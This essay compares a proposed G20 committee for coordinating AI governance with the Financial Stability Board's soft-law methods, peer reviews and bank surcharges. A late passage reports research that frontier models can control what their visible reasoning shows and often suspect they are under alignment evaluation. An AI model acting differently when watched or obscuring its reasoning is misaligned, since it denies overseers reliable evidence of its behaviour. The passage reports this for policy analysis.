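# A G20 Committee for AI Governance and the Precedent of the Financial Stability Board

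## What the proposed G20 committee would do

The proposed G20 Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (CCGAI) would coordinate the many organizations now making rules for AI. Its closest precedent is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 to coordinate national financial authorities and the international groups that write financial standards.

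The Group of Twenty (G20) is an informal forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members account for 85% of world GDP and about two-thirds of the world's population, according to CAIDP's *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*. Finance ministers first met as the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and heads of government first did so in November 2008, during the global financial crisis. The G20 has no charter or permanent secretariat, its presidency passes to another member each year, and all members must agree to its decisions. *Untapped potential* (Benson and Zürn, 2019) calls it "no more than a deliberative forum".

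Several "engagement groups" feed ideas into the G20 summits, including the Business 20, the Civil Society 20 and Think20. In Think20, think tanks write short, non-binding policy briefs for the year's presidency. One of these briefs, *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the committee for Saudi Arabia's presidency in 2020. Thorsten Jelinek of the Taihe Institute, a Chinese think tank; Danil Kerimi of the World Economic Forum; and Wendell Wallach of Yale University's bioethics center wrote the brief. They published a revised version in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2021.

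### Why coordinate, and why through the G20

Jelinek and colleagues start from the claim that no single country can contain the risks of AI. Some are direct threats in a particular domain: stronger and better-aimed cyberattacks, new kinds of attack on physical systems, and accidents that attackers can exploit. Others are what they call "structural imbalances" that build up over years: easy access to autonomous weapons, a shifting balance of power between state, economy and society, and mass job losses, which would hit low- and middle-income countries hardest.

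They argue that governments acting separately cope badly with such risks, partly because AI is a collection of different technologies whose dangers vary by use and place, and partly because it changes faster than regulators can write rules. Competition for leadership in AI makes countries and firms less careful. States also have different political systems, so their rules tend to conflict.

The digital world was already a regime complex, political scientists' term for a set of overlapping international bodies and rules on one subject with no single authority above them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes an example from environmental law of the trouble this can cause. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals spare the ozone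 layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol promoted gases that climate negotiators wanted to cut. No body had authority over both ozone and climate policy, and governments took nearly three decades to amend the protocol.

AI governance was heading the same way in 2020. In a webinar that May, published as Carnegie Council's *Agile Global Governance* (2020), Wallach recalled that very little was happening internationally when he began planning a world congress on AI governance. Since then, the United Nations, the G7, the World Economic Forum, the G20 and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had moved into the field. Cihon and colleagues add that many of the organizations involved have patchy membership, were not created for AI and lack effective enforcement.

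Jelinek and colleagues propose metagovernance, which means coordinating the bodies that govern a subject rather than governing it directly. They grant that decentralized arrangements have clear advantages, such as finding problems early and fitting solutions to local needs. But they think those advantages disappear once trust between states is falling and each government wants "digital sovereignty", because national schemes then turn into digital nationalism and weaken one another. Most of their case depends on this claim, which they support mainly with general theory about international relations. They give no example of a national or regional AI rule that failed for lack of global coordination.

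Jelinek and colleagues say they chose the G20 for its influence on international policy. Another reason to choose it is that it includes China and Russia, which the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, does not. The G7 had also recently failed to set up an international panel on AI. Canada and France proposed the panel in 2018, but the United States vetoed it in the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD. They led to the Global Partnership on AI, which began in 2020 with 15 founding members, not including China. Jelinek and colleagues say their committee would complement the partnership.

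### The design

The committee would be a permanent body of heads of state and government and "key non-state representatives", led by co-chairs who rotate annually. Its members would first agree on a charter that sets out goals and procedures. Jelinek and colleagues propose five units below the committee: an advisory group, a working group, a "cooperation accelerator", a "policy incubator" and an observatory with a help desk. They say little about each unit's daily work and don't specify a budget or staff size.

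The proposal is more specific about four features that the whole structure should have. "Comprehensive coordination" means formal links between the committee, the G20's own task forces and engagement groups, and outside organizations, so that the committee can divide work among them. The committee could also help prepare and negotiate treaties. "Accountable procedures" means that decisions follow transparent rules that members must justify. These rules should also be "sanctionable", though the proposal doesn't explain who would sanction whom. The structure should also keep some of the G20's informality and include a procedure for tolerating ambiguity and conflict where members cannot agree.

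Under "strategic foresight", staff would monitor how AI and AI policy develop, issue early warnings, and map where existing rules agree, conflict or are missing. They would also grade the committee's own performance on six criteria: coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy, sustainability and epistemic quality. "Public consultation" would give civil society groups and countries outside the G20 a separate secretariat through which to contribute to official policy discussions. This is meant to address the objection that twenty-odd members would be setting the direction for everyone else.

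The agenda has seven themes:

- digital sovereignty, and how to balance it with multilateralism
- an inclusive digital economy, including a just transformation of work
- market power imbalances, especially the needs of developing countries
- international security and the spread of offensive cyber technologies
- system failures and the exploitation of engineering loopholes
- AI for the common good, for example in health, energy and food
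- the coordination architecture itself, since failed governance is also a risk

That is a very wide remit for a body with little institutional structure. Jelinek and colleagues acknowledge that security is generally not a G20 subject, but include it because disputes over AI security could split the regime complex further. They would leave some themes to other organizations, with the committee as the primary coordinator.

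The committee would build on existing G20 work. The G20 adopted AI principles in 2019, derived from those of the OECD, and has kept a repository of digital policies since Argentina's presidency in 2018. Under the proposal, this repository would also store the committee's findings. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, reads nine years of G20 documents as evidence of a cooperative approach that has survived changes of presidency. But agreeing on documents is a modest kind of cooperation, and the committee would have to work on actual rules.

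### Where its power would end

Jelinek and colleagues rule out direct enforcement authority for the committee, which they consider neither feasible nor desirable. The committee also "would not promulgate new governance instruments" but would publicize and promote those that others have made or proposed. This is in slight tension with the idea that it might help negotiate treaties, but the two are compatible if states still sign the treaties.

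Suppose two G20 members pass conflicting rules for AI systems that rank job applicants. Country A requires vendors to keep every applicant's data for five years so that inspectors can check for discrimination. Country B requires vendors to delete the data after thirty days to protect privacy. A vendor can then no longer sell the same version in both countries.

The committee's observatory could enter both laws in the repository and report that they conflict. It would rely on what governments publish or choose to send, because the proposal doesn't let it demand information. The consultation secretariat could then collect evidence from the vendor, employers, applicants, and countries outside the G20 where the product is sold. The working group could then bring the two regulators together with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards, to look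 for a rule that serves both laws' purposes. For example, the vendor could perhaps keep audit records after removing everything that identifies a person. If the regulators supported the idea, the committee would encourage ISO to draft the standard, because it would not issue standards itself.

The heads of government could now recommend the compromise, but they would seek consensus, and both A and B have a seat. If B objects, the committee can note the disagreement, continue the discussion and try again the following year. If B agrees, nothing changes for the vendor until B's parliament or regulator amends the law. The committee could not order the amendment, decide which country is right or penalize delay, and Jelinek and colleagues do not provide for members to review one another's compliance. The committee could only report publicly that the two laws still conflict.

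G20 texts already stay within this boundary. The *Chair's Statement* from an AI task force meeting in Cape Town in September 2025 records support for trustworthy AI in the public sector "in accordance with applicable legal frameworks", which means each country's own law still applies.

A compromise of this kind is soft law, meaning agreed rules that do not legally bind any state and take effect only when national authorities adopt them. *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), by Wallach and the legal scholar Gary Marchant, lists several indirect ways to give such rules some force. Insurers could make cover conditional on following a standard. Governments and large companies could require their suppliers to follow it. The US Federal Trade Commission could treat a firm's broken promise to follow it as deception of consumers. The 2020 brief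 includes none of these methods. They all put pressure on firms rather than governments, so country B's deletion rule in the example would still stand.

### How much to centralize

Jelinek and colleagues rely heavily on Cihon and colleagues, who studied the history of other international institutions for lessons about AI. Cihon and colleagues define centralization as the degree to which coordination, oversight or regulation of an issue sits with a single global institution. The committee would be a mild case of centralization, since it would take on coordination but not regulation.

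Some historical evidence supports a central body. Cihon and colleagues point to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. A single forum is also cheaper to attend than several, which matters to poor states and civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

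Large negotiations, however, take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. A central institution also gives lobbyists a single target, may not adapt when the problem changes, and can discredit better proposals that come later if it fails in public. Strict rules drive members away, so an institution that wants wide membership has to weaken its rules. Other considerations can favor either a central institution or several separate ones. For instance, states can choose among competing forums for the one that suits them, which sometimes breaks a deadlock and sometimes causes one.

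These lessons are mixed for the committee. The WTO's influence rests on binding rules, so the committee, which would have none, could not expect the same deference. It would avoid the long negotiation of a binding treaty but would still have to negotiate its charter. It clearly chooses breadth over depth. The most relevant risk seems to be that an institution that neither works nor collapses "may become a blockade against better efforts", which Cihon and colleagues mention almost in passing. They also warn that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation.

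Cihon and colleagues therefore advise waiting until researchers have measured whether the existing bodies contradict one another, take steps to cooperate, and fill gaps on their own initiative. Jelinek and colleagues disagree, calling global coordination urgent. Yet the monitoring that Cihon and colleagues want is close to what the committee's observatory would do, and they suggest that the OECD's AI Policy Observatory or a UN coordination board could do it without any new institution. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* later argued that a distributed "network of networks" suits AI better than a centralized system.

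### The obstacles the authors concede

Jelinek and colleagues expect resistance. Great-power competition, nationalism and populism make governments afraid of losing influence to a common body. The G20 has a record of refusing to reform itself. Large companies, through the Business 20, may want to keep their privileged, informal access to leaders.

They place their hope in the middle powers, which gained a say through the G20 and have a strong interest in multilateralism. Benson and Zürn's history partly supports this. Middle powers did most to develop the summit formats, and a Canadian prime minister, Paul Martin, campaigned for a G20 of leaders years before it met. But the leaders met only when the 2008 financial crisis forced them to, so middle-power enthusiasm was not enough on its own.

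Jelinek and colleagues' answer on business is less developed. They recommend public-private partnerships with a vision of a "caring digital economy", and managing essential digital resources as a commons. Firms seem to have little reason to trade their access to the G20 for that. Benson and Zürn recount how the coal industry used special access to the 2014 Brisbane summit to promote coal as a solution to energy poverty.

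A full committee would need new money and the consensus of all G20 members, and the paper acknowledges that asking for both might cause the plan to fail. It therefore proposes a Coordinating Forum for the Governance of AI as a smaller, more practical first step that would require no reform of the G20. Governments and other stakeholders would attend voluntarily but regularly, discuss what a future committee should look like, and follow up with joint declarations and tasks.

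Benson and Zürn, who want a chartered G20 for all subjects, say the immediate prospect of their proposals is "close to zero", but add that opposition can fade. The governors of the International Monetary Fund agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies more votes, and the US Congress approved the change in December 2015 after long resistance.

### The proposal and the Financial Stability Board

Jelinek and colleagues do not mention the FSB in the 2020 brief, even in its references, or in the abstract of the 2021 article. For the committee itself, they cite Wallach and Marchant's 2019 article, *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*. That article builds on the "governance coordinating committee", an idea the two had promoted since 2015. Wallach and Marchant compared it to an orchestra conductor, who plays no instrument but keeps the players together.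 The committee they described would collect information on all significant governance efforts, find gaps and overlaps, warn of new problems and leave other institutions' authority intact. Much of the G20 committee's design matches that description.

The idea of turning the G20 into a chartered "metagovernor" comes largely from Benson and Zürn, who have a low opinion of the G20's work in finance. They think its leaders left major structural reforms untouched after 2008 because there was no central authority to organize the response. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of AI governance proposals, lists the committee among plans to adapt an existing institution, separately from plans to copy another body's model.

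The committee proposal does not cite the FSB as a precedent, but a Think20 brief for the next presidency did. In it, T20 Italy (2021) urged the G20 to create a Digital Stability Board just as it had created the FSB. The FSB is still the closest thing to a trial of the committee idea, because the G20 created it and it, like the proposed committee, works without legal power over its members.

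## How the Financial Stability Board coordinates, and with what results

The FSB replaced a weaker body, the Financial Stability Forum (FSF). The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors set up the FSF in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, on the advice of Hans Tietmeyer, the head of Germany's central bank. It brought their officials together with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the main standard-setting bodies, international groups of regulators that each write common rules for one field. A few other financial centers joined later, including Hong Kong and Singapore, but mainland China, India and Brazil had no seat. The FSF had a handful of staff, and its members made no formal commitments.

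In April 2009 the G20 leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with seats for all G20 countries, a broader mandate and a charter. The working method changed less, and officials still met in Basel, agreed on what needed fixing, and went home to persuade their own governments.

### Members, money and commitments

The FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks, financial regulators, international organizations and standard-setting bodies. The FSB (2021) counted 68 member institutions, comprising authorities from 25 jurisdictions, ten of them emerging or developing economies, and ten international bodies. Six regional groups consult about 70 jurisdictions that are not members. Only the Plenary, in which all members meet, can make decisions, and it does so by consensus. It appoints a part-time, unpaid chair. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank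 of England, has held the post since July 2025.

The FSB is very small, with 35 staff in March 2021 and costs of 12.7 million Swiss francs for the year. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, paid about 97% of those costs and provided the offices free of charge. The FSB has no assets and formally employs no one, since its staff have contracts with the BIS. Jelinek and colleagues feared that a request for new money could defeat their proposal for an AI committee. The FSB largely avoided that problem because the BIS covers most of its costs.

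Under the charter, members commit to keep their financial sectors open and transparent, implement international standards, and undergo peer review. In a peer review, the other members examine one member's rules and practice, or one topic across the whole membership, and publish their findings. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* describes these reviews as an obligation of membership, but the obligation is political. Everything the FSB produces is soft law, and it prints on its reports that its decisions "shall not be binding or give rise to any legal rights or obligations".

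### The working cycle

The FSB usually begins a round of work by looking for weak points in the financial system. Member authorities share what they see in their own markets, and the chair passes the main concerns to the G20. Bailey (2026), for instance, warned of a disorderly fall in markets and of risks from frontier AI models in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. The members then agree on priorities, partly at the request of the G20 presidency, so the work plan changes somewhat every year.

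Rules for crypto-assets show the later steps. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB Thematic Peer Review on the FSB Global Regulatory Framework* (2025), India's G20 presidency asked the FSB in 2023 to coordinate a regulatory framework for them. When a problem falls within one field, the FSB leaves the drafting to that field's standard-setting body: the Basel Committee for banks, the International Organization of Securities Commissions for securities markets, or the International Association of Insurance Supervisors for insurers. Crypto-assets cut across these fields, so the FSB wrote the recommendations itself, in consultation with those bodies, and finished them the same year. It kept them general, as it usually does, so that each country could fit them to its own law.

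The FSB and the standard-setting bodies then share the job of monitoring whether members adopt the recommendations. They do this under a framework that G20 leaders endorsed in 2011, which reserves the closest scrutiny for priority areas. In October 2025 the FSB (2025) published a peer review of the crypto framework across its members. It found progress on crypto markets in general, but slower progress on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. It warned that firms could exploit the gaps by moving to places with laxer rules.

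The FSB then looked at individual countries. On November 11, 2026, it published a peer review of Türkiye that called on the country to strengthen its rules for crypto-assets and stablecoins, according to Euronews' *FSB* (2026). The Turkish authorities will decide whether anything changes, because the FSB can't fine Türkiye, close a Turkish exchange or set a binding deadline. But Turkish officials now face public criticism from colleagues they meet regularly, and investors can read it too.

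This goes further than the proposed AI committee could. In the earlier example of two countries with conflicting rules on job applicants' data, the committee could only report the conflict. The FSB can compare a member's rules with a text that the member helped to agree, and the member has promised to submit to the comparison.

The FSB reports the results to the G20 and uses them in its own work. If many members haven't adopted a recommendation, the danger it was meant to reduce may remain, or the recommendation may be badly designed.

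### From a score to a capital surcharge

The procedure for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) is the clearest case of soft law turning into hard requirements. A G-SIB is a bank whose failure could damage the world financial system, so it must hold extra capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The first list of G-SIBs dates from November 2011, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

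The Basel Committee designed the scoring. It uses 13 indicators in five categories, each of which counts for a fifth of the score. For each indicator, the bank's figure is divided by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. The Basel Committee (2025) publishes these totals, so that outsiders can follow the calculation. One point equals a hundredth of a percent of the total. An invented bank might score as follows:

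| Category | Share of the sample's total | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3.0% | 300 |
| Links to other financial institutions | 2.4% | 240 |
| Difficulty of replacing its services | 2.0% | 200 |
| Complexity | 3.6% | 360 |
| Cross-border activity | 2.5% | 250 |
| **Score (average)** | | **270** |

Banks with 130 to 229 points go into bucket 1, 230 to 329 into bucket 2, 330 to 429 into bucket 3, and so on up to bucket 5. The surcharge is 1.0% of risk-weighted assets in bucket 1, 1.5% in bucket 2 and 2.0% in bucket 3. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with the riskier ones counted more heavily.) With 270 points, the invented bank is in bucket 2. If its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion, it needs $15 billion of extra capital. If it then expands its derivatives business and its share of complexity rises to 6.8%, its score rises to 334. That puts it in bucket 3, and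 it needs $20 billion.

Banks can move between buckets on the FSB's list of global systemically important banks. The latest list, released on November 25, 2026, has the same 29 banks as the year before, but BNP Paribas rose from bucket 2 to bucket 3 and Japan's MUFG fell from bucket 2 to bucket 1, the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reported in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). Changes in the banks' complexity affected their scores most. JPMorgan Chase is alone in bucket 4, and bucket 5 is empty.

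National authorities, not the list itself, require banks such as BNP Paribas to hold the extra capital, as Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB publishes 2025 G-SIB list* (2025) explains, and they can ask for more. In 2015 the US Federal Reserve adopted its own second formula, which generally produces higher surcharges than Basel's. The FSB's role is modest. The Basel Committee wrote the formula, supervisors collect the data, and domestic law makes the result binding. The FSB publishes the results by bank name every November, which makes it awkward for any government to exempt its own banks.

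### What members have adopted

Few of the FSB's other projects have worked as smoothly. In 2025 South Africa's G20 presidency asked for a review of how the FSB monitors adoption, amid concern that members' commitment was weakening. Randal Quarles, who chaired the FSB until 2021, leads the review with four serving Plenary members, so the interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), is close to a self-assessment. It also relies on monitoring already published. In it, Quarles writes of "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". This criticism is more credible because the reviewers had little reason to exaggerate the problems.

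The most important delays concern Basel III, the bank capital and liquidity standards that the Basel Committee published in 2010 and completed in 2017. Members have adopted most of the 2010 standards, though often well after the deadline. They were supposed to apply the 2017 standards by January 2023, but as of September 2025, Britain and the United States had not finished implementing them. Britain planned to do so at the start of 2027. US regulators had proposed rules in 2023 but met too much opposition to adopt them, and had announced no new timetable. The European Union had finished its rules for banks' trading risks but postponed them, as had Britain. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, India, Mexico and Türkiye also had gaps in implementation.

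A count of countries understates this problem because the US, British and EU banking systems are so large. G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, usually to urge full and timely adoption. Even so, the FSB expects full implementation to come nearly 20 years after Basel III began.

Progress on other reforms varies. Reforms of derivatives markets are largely complete. Most members can now wind up a failing bank in an orderly way (known as resolution), but some still lack the necessary funding arrangements or legal powers. Rules for investment funds that could face sudden withdrawals are uneven. The FSB began listing systemically important insurers in 2013, suspended the practice from 2020, and ended it in 2022 in favor of a broader assessment of risks across the insurance sector.

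The FSB's project to make cross-border payments faster and cheaper, which began in 2020, has done worse. The FSB considers its 2027 targets unlikely to be met, and its indicators for 2025 were only slightly better than those for 2023, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments*. The project depends on thousands of private firms as well as on governments, so consensus among officials has limited effect.

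The review's second report, from October 2026, covers how the FSB could develop its policies to improve adoption, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20*. That focus seems sensible, because closer monitoring can show that a member is late but can do little about a rule that the member's parliament or banks never wanted.

### Whether the system is safer

In a 2021 evaluation of the effects of its too-big-to-fail reforms, the FSB concluded that they had made large banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and that the benefits clearly outweighed the costs. Systemically important banks' capital ratios had roughly doubled since 2011. Investors still lent to these banks somewhat more cheaply because they expected governments to rescue them, although this advantage had shrunk since the crisis.

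Credit Suisse tested those conclusions two years later. It was a G-SIB that met its capital requirements, and the authorities had a plan for its resolution. The plan relied on "bail-in", in which a failing bank's creditors take losses or become shareholders so that taxpayers don't have to pay. When customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the Swiss government instead used emergency powers to arrange a takeover by UBS, backed by public liquidity support and a guarantee against some losses.

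In its October 2023 review of that year's bank failures, the FSB argued that the bail-in plan had been a workable alternative and that the framework was sound. It also found weaknesses, including legal obstacles to cross-border bail-ins and the need for public funds that a bank in resolution can draw on. Whether the plan would have worked is hard to check, since the authorities chose something else. In the reforms' favor, shareholders and holders of the riskiest bonds did lose heavily, and the failure didn't set off a chain of others. An October 2026 FSB peer review found that members still had work to do on public funding to ensure that resolution remains a credible option for large banks.

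Bailey (2025), in *Strengthening global financial resilience*, credits the FSB's reforms with helping to contain the fallout from the pandemic, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the 2023 banking turmoil. Quarles proposes a stricter test, which is that public authorities should rarely have to intervene in extraordinary ways if the reforms work. The record is mixed by that test. Central banks had to rescue markets in March 2020, and in 2023 US authorities protected all depositors of two failed regional banks, even those with deposits above the insurance limit. But banks were much better capitalized in 2020 than in 2008, and much of the trouble in 2020 started outside banking, where the reforms had gone less far.

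### How much the FSB caused

Much of this would probably have happened without the FSB. The Basel Committee had existed since 1974 and had written two earlier sets of capital rules without such a board to coordinate it. The US Congress passed its main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in July 2010, over a year before the first G-SIB list. Governments that had just paid for bank rescues wanted stricter rules for their own reasons.

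The timing of adoption also suggests that monitoring had a limited effect. Members most fully adopted the reforms agreed soon after the crisis, and progress then slowed even though the FSB kept monitoring them. The FSB suggests that the crisis may have motivated members while it was still recent, and that the pandemic later distracted them. The later reforms may also have been harder to adopt. But if peer pressure were the main reason members adopted reforms, progress should have slowed less.

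The FSB's own contribution is easier to see where no existing body had the job. It wrote the common standard for resolving failing financial firms and the requirement that G-SIBs issue enough debt for a bail-in. It also promoted crisis management groups, in which supervisors from a global bank's home and host countries plan together for its failure. National governments would have struggled to produce these separately. The FSB may also have had more influence on countries whose banks did not fail in 2008. China had less domestic reason to adopt the new rules, yet five Chinese banks are now subject to the surcharge.

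Observers disagree about how important the FSB is. Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury secretary, called the new body a fourth pillar of global economic governance, alongside the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. The political scientist Eric Helleiner doubted this from the start, because the FSB had few staff and no formal power. In *The Status Quo Crisis* (2014), he treats it as one of several post-crisis reforms that changed less than their sponsors promised. The FSB also has a legitimacy problem, because most countries have no seat in its Plenary, yet their banks and regulators face pressure to follow its standards.

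The legal scholar Pierre-Hugues Verdier attributes the weak spots to regulators answering to their own governments and legislatures. As a result, he argues, international networks of regulators do well when everyone gains from a common rule and badly when countries disagree over who should bear the cost. The US delay on Basel III fits this account.

Peter Knaack's 2015 study of derivatives shows a different limit. G20 leaders agreed in 2009 that standardized derivatives should pass through central clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller in case one of them defaults. The United States and the European Union wrote this into law separately, then argued for years over whose rules applied to trades between them. Knaack regards this as a failure of coordination. The FSB now counts the derivatives reforms as largely complete. Both judgments can be right, because adoption figures don't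 measure whether the adopted rules are compatible, which is a serious gap in the evidence about a coordinating body.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner gives the best-known defense in *The System Worked* (2014), arguing that global economic governance responded well to the crisis. Trade stayed open, the world economy recovered faster than it had after 1929, and regulators agreed on the first Basel III standards in about two years, much faster than on Basel II. His argument is persuasive for the period he covers, but most of the delays Quarles describes came later, and the FSB was only one of many institutions involved in the response.

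## Whether AI can be coordinated in the way finance is

*A Global Governance Framework for Digital Technologies* (Fay and Medhora, 2021), the Think20 brief that called for a Digital Stability Board, bases its case on a comparison between the social media platforms of 2021 and the banks of the 1990s. It describes both as huge, transnational, opaque and lightly regulated. The prevailing view in the 1990s was that self-interest and reputation would keep banks careful, and the 2008 crisis refuted it. The brief dismisses the Financial Stability Forum as a "talk shop" and credits the FSB with pushing reform past powerful vested interests.

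Fay and Medhora give their board five tasks. It would coordinate standards and policies for data, AI and platforms, on subjects from privacy to electoral integrity. It would monitor their adoption, and the platforms would undergo peer review. It would also assess risks in the digital economy, test new forms of regulation, and share its findings with other organizations. Assessing the risks would require access to the platforms' data and algorithms. Fay and Medhora expect the platforms to resist, but point out that regulators already have similar access to banks and drug companies.

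They attribute the FSB's success partly to open forums that include civil society. This seems generous, since only officials decide in the FSB's Plenary.

In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board in *Foreign Affairs*. The board would try to stop disruptions caused by AI from destabilizing world politics, with support from national regulators and standard-setting bodies. They called their approach "technoprudentialism", after macroprudential policy, which protects the financial system as a whole rather than each bank separately. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from Bremmer's consultancy Eurasia Group, defines the approach as finding and reducing systemic risks from new technologies before they occur, without stifling innovation.

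The US delay on Basel III and the transatlantic dispute over derivatives cast doubt on Eurasia Group's further claim that bodies such as the FSB operate "largely above normal politics and geopolitics". The comparison is sounder on the narrower point that financial regulators broadly agree on what a bank failure is and why they should prevent it.

| | FSB | Proposed G20 committee | Digital Stability Board |
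|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Finance ministries, central banks, regulators, international bodies | Heads of state and government, "key non-state representatives" | Governments, regulators, standard-setting bodies, civil society, platforms |
| Tasks | Find weak points, agree on recommendations, monitor adoption | Map existing rules, give warnings, divide up work | Coordinate standards, monitor adoption, assess risks, test new regulation, inform other bodies |
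| Relation to rule-writers | They are members; the FSB fills gaps between them | Formal links; issues no rules of its own | Its own working group would set standards |
| Means of pressure | Membership commitments, published peer reviews | Public reports | Monitoring, peer review of platforms, reports to the G20 |

The committee would seat heads of state, while the FSB seats regulators. Leaders can commit a whole government, which is useful because responsibility for AI is spread across ministries of industry, defense, justice and education. But G20 leaders normally meet once a year, they can't spend days on the wording of a technical test, and in many countries they aren't allowed to instruct an independent regulator. In finance, the leaders set the direction, and officials in Basel work out the details between summits. G20 leaders can already discuss AI at any summit, so AI mostly lacks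 the officials to do the detailed work, and the committee's working group would have to fill that role.

### Authorities with legal powers

The FSB can manage without legal power of its own because its members have it. A bank needs a license, and its supervisor can send in inspectors, block a dividend or withdraw the license. The large economies have no common equivalent for AI, although the gap is narrower than in 2020.

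The European Union comes closest. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test those models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China can act earlier, because since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. But that assessment concentrates on the content a service might produce, so Chinese and European regulators who compared their findings would often find that they had examined different things.

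The United States has no federal law on frontier models, but California, New York and Illinois have rules for the companies that develop them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has summarized these rules in a guide for the companies' staff. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws, and the most burdensome state proposals failed. The federal government still has influence over developers. As Seers reported for Reuters, the administration tightly controlled the rollout of Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, and at one point restricted it to US nationals. But this was a decision about one model, and other countries cannot adopt or review it as they could a rule.

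Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with three years' experience of testing frontier models but no power to regulate them. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". A meeting of AI authorities would therefore bring together a regulator that can impose fines, a licensing office for content, a few US states and a testing institute.

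Finance has had similar gaps. US states regulate insurance, and they take part in the international association of insurance supervisors through their own national body. Many countries had no authority able to wind up a large bank until after 2011, when the FSB told them to designate one in its standard on resolution. So a coordinating body can help create the authorities it coordinates. But the FSB had a much easier start, because those countries already licensed and inspected their banks.

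### Bodies that write the standards

The supervisors who write the Basel Committee's standards are largely the people who apply them. In AI, different groups do these jobs. ISO and the IEC, which sets electrical standards, write AI standards through a joint committee of national standards bodies. These bodies often send experts from companies. The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, specifies how an organization should manage its use of AI. An auditor can certify a company under it without finding out how dangerous the company's models are. The OECD's principles call for AI to be robust and safe but set no thresholds.

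An international network of national AI safety institutes is more like the Basel Committee, since its members are public bodies with technical staff. AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. The network dates from 2024 and completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. It works mainly on how to evaluate models rather than on what results developers must achieve.

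The most specific thresholds come from the developers. Twelve of them have published policies on what they will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that such policies share several features, including testing before and after release and conditions for halting development. But each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, as if every bank chose its own capital requirement.

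Standards can develop from modest beginnings. The Basel Committee had existed for 14 years before it published its first capital accord in 1988, and AISI hopes that its best practices will later inform formal standards. Fay and Medhora see the fragmentation of standards work as a reason to create a board, which would start with a working group on digital standards. The FSB did something similar when it wrote the recommendations on crypto-assets itself. The G20 committee could not do this because it would issue no instruments of its own. This is a greater limitation in AI than it would be in banking, because AI's main standards are missing.

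### Measuring the risk

A capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets. Both numbers come from audited accounts, and a ratio of 12% means roughly the same in Tokyo as in Frankfurt. Some variation remains because banks may use their own models to weigh some risks. In 2013 the Basel Committee found that differences between those models could shift a 10% ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

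METR's "time horizon" is the nearest thing to a common scale for frontier models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

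Regulators in different countries could use this scale to compare developers, but it measures only ability. A model that can do 27 hours of programming may be harmless or very dangerous, depending on its safeguards and users. The scale also works best for tasks where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is weak evidence of how the same models would perform at other tasks, such as planning a cyberattack.

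Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. In one AISI test, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be being evaluated for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

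Bank supervisors face a similar problem. Some banks shrink their balance sheets at the end of the year, when supervisors take the figures for the G-SIB score, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. Averaging works because banks keep records for the rest of the year. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to those records is its written reasoning, which AISI is finding less dependable.

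Access is another difficulty, because a bank can't refuse its supervisor, while Anthropic chose to give METR access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR did see this evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk. Bank supervisors also keep company secrets.

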